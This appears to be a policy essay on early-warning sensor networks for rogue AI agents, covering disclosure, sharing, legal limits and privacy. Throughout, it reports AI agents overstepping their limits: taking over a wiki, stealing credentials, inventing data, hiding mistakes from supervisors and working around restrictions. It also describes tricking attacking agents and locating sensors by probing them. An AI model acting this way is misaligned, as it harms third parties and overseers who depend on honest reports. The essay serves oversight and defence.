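OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack 12 days after the first recorded action, but took much longer to acknowledge the German wiki episode. The agents on the wiki stopped posting on 22 June 2026, apparently because the company had intervened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode. If the company did intervene on 22 June, it had by then known about the episode for at least 75 days.

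Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, cites unnamed OpenAI employees who told Reuters that they had known about the agents' activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and promised to publish one.

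OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out which examples the company will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will contain. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. In *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, Wheatley (2026) writes that OpenAI's agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from their human supervisors. The reports are useful because outsiders could hardly have found most of these cases. A sensor might have recorded the files on the public internet, but not the invented data.

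The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to investigate and publish. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that a law covering every company would be more durable.

Outsiders also find it hard to check what a developer discloses. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) notes that OpenAI gave outside investigators six days at its offices, limited them to one part of the incident and did not let them use the internal model that was largely responsible. About 10% of the agents' logs no longer existed. The investigators had to rely on AI to read the rest, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found that its analysis was often wrong or overconfident.

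Anthropic's broader account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes how Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". The police website had received the tip immediately but marked it as spam. As with the wiki's administrator, the people who had the evidence didn't know what it was, and the company that could have told them had not yet noticed. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after Anthropic found the tip.

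### Sharing between companies

The most detailed proposal for sharing these incidents is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the draft timetable:

1. Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible.
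2. They send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
3. They publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate.
4. They report what they have fixed within 90 days.

Members would have to report unauthorised access to somebody else's system, leaks of confidential information and some near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer couldn't leave out a break-in because its agent thought the target was simulated. Members would also keep the agent's prompts, tool calls and permissions, which could fill the empty authorisation field in a sensor's report.

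If the 30-day period for the German wiki had started on 22 June, a public account would have been due on 22 July, 45 days before OpenAI confirmed the case. But the rule on unauthorised access might not have applied to a wiki that anybody could edit, and the words "where appropriate" allow for delay.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to the confidential system through which American pilots report safety problems to NASA. Pilots have a strong reason to use that system, because the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. SAFE offers no such protection, and it was still a draft open for comment when the foundation published it in August. An exchange also can't pass on incidents from developers that haven't joined, a weakness suggested by the title of Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA's Open Security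 AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*.

Leading developers can share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is voluntary and often informal, from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority. Informal sharing can be quick, but the public can't tell how often it happens or what it leaves out. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies also hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

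A direct channel could have helped in July. If Hugging Face had sent the server name in its evidence to every major developer when it announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI could have recognised the name as its own about four days before it made the connection.

Some findings concern several developers, since a trick that makes one company's agent misbehave may also work on other companies' agents. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, a free system that sends a single report to everybody who needs it. When it was released in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

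### Hotlines for agents

*Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Sizov, 2026) describes two services that began accepting reports from AI agents about other agents in September 2026. Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents that can read web pages but not post anything. The agent writes its message into the address of a page on the hotline's site and tries to open that page. The site's server records the address, including the message. Agents on the German wiki had used a similar loophole to post their notes. The other service, agenthotline.ai, is for agents with full internet access. It also accepts reports from people, and senders can make their reports public.

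Some experimental evidence suggests that agents would use a reporting hotline. Sizov describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems and one found a way to cheat. The cheating spread, but about a quarter of the agents opposed it by checking the false proofs, warning others and complaining to the organisers. When they got no support, they reported the cheats through a tool meant for software faults. Those agents already had the tool, but an agent in a company's test environment would first have to learn that the hotline exists.

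A hotline could reveal plans that no decoy would record, such as agents in a private network agreeing to hide their work. Its reports would need checking, because a person or a hostile agent could easily send a false one. Reports could also contain a company's secrets. If an operator has forbidden contact with outsiders, an agent that reports other agents to the hotline is acting without authorisation. A developer could avoid this by giving its agents an internal hotline and permission to use it, though outsiders would then depend on the developer to pass the reports on.

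### How a published report can reveal a sensor

Publication worked well in 2026, when outsiders used the posts from the German wiki to find more sites. If the researchers had kept the data secret, outsiders could not have found those sites or checked the earlier findings. But the wiki's edit history was already public, so publishing it did not expose a sensor, whereas a honeypot stops working once attackers know its address.

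Even a report without addresses can reveal where sensors are. In 2005, Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon described a *probe response attack* on networks that publish statistics, using the SANS Internet Storm Center as their example. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The attacker divides the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses into 65,536 groups and contacts each group on a different port.
2. The next day, the network's public report shows activity on an unusual port. One of the 65,536 addresses in that port's group must belong to a sensor.
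3. The attacker contacts each address in that group on a different port.
4. The following report shows which port was used, and so which address is the sensor.

Ordinary traffic on the same ports and a large number of sensors slow the search, but in simulations the researchers could still locate the sensors in less than a week.

Operators of sensors for AI agents want to publish what each visitor wrote, which could make the sensors much easier to find. An attacker could try a different invented password at every address. If the network then published the passwords it had recorded, the attacker could use them to identify the sensors after a single round. Publishing exact timings carries a similar risk. Amazon published the number of actions in an agent's visit to MadPot and the visit's length to the second, so whoever ran that agent could probably find the visit in their own logs and learn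 the sensor's address. Losing one sensor would matter little to Amazon, which has tens of thousands, but it would be a serious loss for a university with five.

### Releasing findings in stages

A network can make its sensors harder to find by publishing less detail, publishing later, or both. If it releases only monthly totals, each round of a probe response attack takes a month instead of a day, and moving some sensors between rounds makes earlier results out of date. It could also leave out anything that fewer than three sensors recorded. That would hide an attacker's unique password, but it would also hide an agent that visited only one decoy, which may be an important sighting. The network would have to share such sightings privately.

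Different recipients also need different things, so one workable plan would be to release findings in stages.

| Recipient | Information | Timing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or hosting company that may be involved | Full record of the visit | Within hours | Red |
| Sensor hosts and national response teams | Method, fingerprint and phrases to search for | Within days | Amber |
| Public | Counts by region and type of decoy | Every month | Clear |
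| Public | Edited description of each confirmed case | After 30 days | Clear |
| Outside researchers | Full data from retired decoys | After the decoys close | Green or clear |

Analysts would remove passwords, exact times and the visitor's own wording from the public description. They would also have to remove distinctive wording from the amber version, or check whether it appeared at more than one sensor, because one careless recipient could pass it on. Other people often need the removed details to search their own logs, so the amber group should be fairly large. Owners of old wikis would probably never join that group, which is a good reason to publish phrases from public websites in full.

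The company in the first row may have the most to hide, and a fixed publication date limits how long it can delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A sensor network could give a developer 30 days, as in the SAFE draft, and publish sooner if the agent is still attacking people.

Early publication can also warn the agents, as it did with the Tencent fleet. An agent trying to avoid detection would learn more from a list of search phrases than from a monthly count. The network could withhold the phrases while an agent was active, provided it had already warned the targets.

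If a network keeps its records secret, outsiders can't check its counts. They couldn't tell, for example, if 10 of the 12 agents it reported were really scripts. A network for AI agents could let approved researchers run their own programs on its records, as CAIDA does with its telescope data, and ask them to classify a random sample of visits without seeing the network's classifications. It could then publish how often the researchers' classifications differed from its own, without revealing its decoys.

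## Who may run such a network, and under what limits?

In the US and the EU, almost anybody may run a decoy and record what visitors do to it, but running code on a visitor's machine without official permission is probably a crime. A non-profit with several funders looks like the best choice to run a whole network, because AI developers and cloud companies have commercial reasons to withhold findings, and few governments would trust a network owned by another government.

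### Five possible operators

| Operator | Access | Independence | Money | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its own agents' instructions and logs | Low, since it would report on itself and its rivals | Ample | Low among rivals |
| Cloud or security company | Many addresses, and some customers' records | Moderate, but it sells protection | Ample | Fair among customers |
| Government | Victims' reports, and records it can demand by law | Depends on the country | Steady until priorities change | High among allies at most |
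| Non-profit or university | Its own sensors, and whatever others share | High if it has several funders | Scarce | Fairly high |
| Volunteers | Public records and a few decoys | High | Almost none | Depends on the person |

A developer can read what its agents were told to do, so it can often quickly tell whether they had permission. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign in its own users' activity. But a developer that ran the network would have to publish its own failures, and OpenAI apparently knew about the German wiki for at least 75 days before acknowledging it.

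Cloud and security companies already run the largest and most convincing decoys. The Record's *Pro-Russian hackers caught bragging about attack on fake water utility* reports that a group called TwoNet claimed to have disrupted a Dutch water facility, which was in fact a decoy built by the security company Forescout. Without Forescout's records, the public might have believed the claim. The main objection to these companies running the network is that they choose which cases to publish and sell products to people frightened by those cases. A cloud company may also find that the offending agent belongs to a paying customer.

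Governments hear from victims who would never talk to a competitor. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals had been using the attack program ARTEX since at least August. The alert included details that no decoy could have supplied. In one set of attacks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026), criminals stole personal records on roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial companies. But China and the US would hardly host sensors that report to each other's governments. A government might also say nothing about an agent that its own spies were running.

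The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, gives police free technical support and works with companies that have suffered break-ins. Its *Technical Summary of Observed Citrix CVE-2023-3519 Incidents* (2023) describes three attack campaigns but slightly changes all the times so that readers cannot learn the real times. Shadowserver's weakness is its funding. In 2020 it had to find new funding and a new data centre within months because its main sponsor, Cisco, had withdrawn.

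Volunteers work fast and are accountable to nobody. Members of Swarmchasers found new sites within hours of the first news story about the German wiki. Trent released the Drosera honeypot for anybody to run and asked readers to find its mistakes. But if a volunteer accuses the wrong company or publishes somebody's private data, there may be no organisation to correct the mistake. Volunteers can also stop when they lose interest.

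Given these strengths, a non-profit could run the collector and decide what to publish, while companies and universities host sensors and volunteers submit what they find. Governments could receive alerts without access to the raw records. If no funder paid more than a fifth of the budget, the network could keep running after losing one, and no funder could easily delay a report about itself.

### Recording visitors

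Operators would have to follow the law where their sensors are, and often the law where the visitors are too. Neither the US nor the EU has a statute specifically about honeypots, so general laws apply.

| Issue | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Recording what a visitor sends | Federal law bans interception but lets a party to a communication record it | Communications are confidential, but a decoy's owner is normally a party |
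| Internet addresses in logs | No general federal privacy law, though some state laws can apply | Often personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Entrapment | A defence against government inducement only | Mainly a limit on police, through the right to a fair trial |
| Attacks launched from a decoy | Possible negligence claims, with little case law | National liability laws |

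The American rule on recording is easy to satisfy when a visitor types a password into a decoy, because the decoy is a party to the communication. It is harder to satisfy when two agents send each other private messages through a decoy chat service, because the owner only carries those messages. The law lets service providers do some monitoring to protect their property, but a decoy's owner has put it online to be attacked and so has a weaker claim to be protecting it. A public message board avoids most of this problem, because the federal law exempts communications that anybody can read. State laws can be stricter.

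In Europe, the main problem is logging visitors' IP addresses. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a dynamic IP address can be personal data if the website's owner has a legal way to find out who was using it. Operators may still collect addresses for network security, which the GDPR recognises as a legitimate interest, but only as far as necessary and proportionate. They must also delete the data when they no longer need it. Publishing a list of "attackers" is riskier than keeping one, because the GDPR puts extra limits on data about criminal offences.

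This problem is most serious for decoys that imitate a free model server. Zenity's decoys received whole working sessions, including one that a programmer had sent by accident. Such a session could easily contain customers' names or a company's unpublished code, though neither the customers nor the company chose to visit a decoy.

People worry too much about entrapment. In American law, it is a defence for someone whom the government induced to commit a crime they weren't already inclined to commit. A private operator can't entrap anybody unless they are working for the police, and leaving a fake password in a file usually gives someone an opportunity to commit a crime without inducing them to. Someone whose shopping assistant used a planted password without being told to would have the simpler defence that they never intended to break in.

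The owner of a decoy may be liable if an intruder uses it to harm someone else. In a decoy run by Sekoia, an intruder tried to misuse the AI agent. If that agent had been able to send email, the intruder could have used it to defraud a stranger, who might then have sued the decoy's owner for negligence. The owner of an ordinary hacked website can argue that the attack was hard to foresee, but this argument would probably fail for the owner of a decoy, who invited attackers. A court would look instead at the precautions the owner took, so blocking or limiting outgoing traffic is a legal safeguard as well as a technical one.

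### Acting on the visitor's machine

An operator can record what a visitor sends or deceive the visitor with a fake key. Both happen on computers that the operator controls or has permission to use. The legal position changes once the operator's code runs on the visitor's machine.

Some researchers stay well within that limit. The security company CloudSEK studied an attacker who directed a fleet of AI agents through the messaging service Telegram. The attacker had left files exposed, and CloudSEK analysed a saved copy of them without running any of the attacker's code or connecting to the attacker's or victims' machines.

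The term "passive hack-back" can hide a legal difference between methods. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (Weinberg, 2025) uses it for methods that identify attackers without direct offensive action, including fake credentials and "environment-specific payloads". A fake Amazon key raises its alert at Amazon and runs no code on the thief's computer. A payload is usually code that runs wherever the thief opens it, so it may be unlawful even if it is called passive.

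BlackSea and ArtexPot clearly exceed these limits. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) studied 12 open-source programs that use AI to attack computers. They found that whoever controls the target can trick the attacking agent into running the target's code, and that for ten of the programs this could lead to control of the attacker's machine. They released BlackSea as a defence built on the same methods. In a later paper, *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues write that such methods are not generally applicable because they "can be considered a form of hack-back", which means breaking into the attacker's computer in return.

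The security company NebuSec describes its *ArtexPot* as "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". Each decoy offers something the ARTEX agent is looking for, and NebuSec's code runs when the agent handles it normally. The Hacker News reports that this worked in 33 of 36 laboratory runs with the first six decoys, and in all eight runs with a seventh. The code ran in the same container as the operator's passwords and keys, although nobody showed that it could get out of the container. NebuSec chose the scenarios, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the decoys would work against attackers on the open internet.

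Hacking back could help a warning network identify who is running an agent, which an ordinary honeypot can rarely do, because the agent's container may hold the key to an account in the operator's name. NebuSec is cautious about this. According to *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026), it designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and disconnect, and it warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many countries.

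Even that brief visit may be unlawful. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access without authorisation and has no exception for self-defence. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 would have created a limited one, but Congress passed neither. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise access "without right", at least when the intruder gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor.

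It would be risky for a defender to argue that nobody broke in because the agent ran the bait by choice. Nearly every victim who opens a malicious email attachment also does so by choice, and courts don't treat that as consent. The argument may be slightly stronger, though still risky, in European countries where the offence requires a security measure, since the tested version of ARTEX put almost no barriers between the agent and its operator's secrets.

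The defender's code may also run on the wrong person's machine. Attackers often work from hijacked machines, so the code could run on a hospital's server. The visitor could also be a security tester hired by the target's owner. In July 2026, code planted for the agents at Hugging Face might have run inside OpenAI's research network. The Honeynet Project, whose volunteers have debated these questions for years, has published an essay titled "No, Executing Offensive Actions Against Our Adversaries Really Does Have High Risk". An operator with a strong reason to enter somebody's machine should take the case to the police, who can obtain legal authority that a private operator can't. In 2021, for example, the FBI got court approval to remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers in the US.

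### Talking to agents that are still running

Sending messages to a group of agents is harder to classify, because an outsider who does this runs no code on the agents' machines but may still change what the agents do. The exchange with the agents on Tencent Cloud is the main example so far.

Eicher and colleagues gave an agent the data it was looking for. It finished the task with their help, so its later actions no longer showed what it would have done alone. Helping an agent can also harm a third party. These agents were trying to get round a map company's protections, and a researcher who fetches the data for them may be doing what the protections were meant to prevent.

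The researchers also asked one agent for details of its operating system and a list of its running programs. They sensibly told it to leave out keys, tokens, passwords and cookies, but the agent still withheld the list. A less careful agent might have sent everything. If a stranger posing as a supplier got the same information from a new employee, the company would reasonably call it a security breach, even if the stranger had asked the employee to leave out passwords.

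Any message sent to the agents may end up in their operator's logs. This is useful if the operator is a company that has lost track of a test, because the company may switch the agents off. But a criminal operator could delete the evidence and move elsewhere. Researchers often can't tell which kind of operator they are dealing with, so they should normally contact the hosting company before messaging the agents. Messaging the agents makes more sense when the host doesn't answer or somebody is in immediate danger. Researchers should then ask only questions that help find the operator, keep a complete transcript, and avoid helping the agents with their task.

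### What developers must report

Two laws require developers to report serious incidents, but both leave out much of what a sensor network would find.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents are those that lead to death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

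California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

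Under these definitions, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the posts on the German wiki, which injured nobody and did little damage. The duty to report the attack on Hugging Face is less clear. The stolen credentials might count as serious harm under the European law, depending on what they gave access to, but would probably not meet California's threshold. Neither law suits early warning well, because the most useful reports concern incidents that have not yet done much harm.

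Both laws put the duty to report on the developer, so a university that records a rogue agent doesn't have to report it. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and the European code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A well-documented message from a sensor network could therefore start these deadlines sooner. SB 53 also requires California to provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office formal alerts about dangerous models, so a network's findings could reach the regulator through the panel.

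Such a message would not help much with an agent that runs on an open-weight model and has no known operator, because the model's developer would have no logs to check.

### The Paris Call and the UN

Governments have begun to promise broader sharing. On 9 November 2026, a group of countries and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential and covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" as well as earlier signs of serious harm. A warning network would produce similar alerts.

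The signatories commit to less than those words suggest. They "recognize the value" of sharing information promptly and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they set no deadline and name nobody to receive the alerts. Their promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers is firmer and could matter more, since employees at OpenAI reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks.

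Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies as signatories to the Paris Call, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* says the declaration remained open to new signatories, which would explain the extra countries on the Dutch list but not why it has one fewer company. The US, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

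Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed, so the promise would cover a repeat of their July incident, but it would not cover the fleet on Tencent Cloud. Amazon, which has the best-documented recording of a probable agent, isn't on either list.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A UN framework could include the countries that stayed out of the Paris Call, and it could cover near misses, which the two reporting laws tend to omit. But this was a request, and a year is very little time for rivals to agree on who may inspect whose AI. A sensor network shouldn't wait for the framework,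 but it could adopt the definitions that governments eventually choose so that its counts are comparable with theirs.

### Could the network become general surveillance?

A network built to detect AI agents could also record people. The risk is small at an unused address or a decoy login server, because ordinary users have no reason to go there. It is larger on sites that both agents and people use. For example, finding an agent among a shop's customers requires examining the customers, and the best browser tests collect details that can also identify a person's device.

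A log of what a personal assistant agent searched for and bought could also reveal its user's illness or pregnancy, even though the user never visited the site. The public records of link-scanning services can be just as sensitive, because people submit links without realising that they may open private documents. A network that copied those records every day would copy the links too.

A single agreement can also give researchers access to much more traffic. *Real-Time Honeypot Forensic Investigation on a German Organized Crime Network* describes one such case. In 2019, German police raided a criminal hosting business in a former NATO bunker. A company later bought the business's internet addresses and temporarily redirected their traffic to honeypots at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which gave researchers an unusual view of a criminal network. The same arrangement at an ordinary hosting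 company would send them traffic from thousands of innocent people.

Narrow collection is the most important safeguard, because nobody can misuse data that the network never had. The operators could limit themselves to their own decoys and to public records that match a known sign of agent activity, and refuse bulk traffic from internet providers. They would miss some discoveries, such as the Tencent fleet, which came to light through a simple count of sites. The network could still do such counts if it kept only totals for each site and discarded the full links.

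*Short retention* conflicts more directly with the network's purpose. Deleting everything after 30 days would protect ordinary visitors, but it would have erased the early urlquery activity long before anybody looked for it. One compromise is to delete unflagged records from private decoys after 30 days and keep copies of public pages for a year in an archive that staff could search only for a stated reason. The system would log every search.

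Outside audits make those rules credible. Auditors could compare the search log with the reasons given, check that records marked as deleted are gone, and publish the number of government requests for data. They should also test whether the network treats its funders like everyone else, by comparing how quickly it reported incidents involving funders with how quickly it reported other incidents.

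The last safeguard is *a right to contest an accusation*. An internet provider may put hundreds of households behind one address, so a warning about one agent could lead websites to block all of them. A company could lose customers because somebody else's agent used its name. European privacy law lets individuals see and correct data about themselves, but it does little for companies or for people elsewhere, so the network would need its own procedure. Before naming anybody, it could send them the evidence and allow a week for a reply, or less during an attack. Somebody outside the network should decide disputed cases. If the accusation was wrong, the network should publish the correction as prominently as the accusation and send it to everyone who received the alert, because their software may still be blocking the address.
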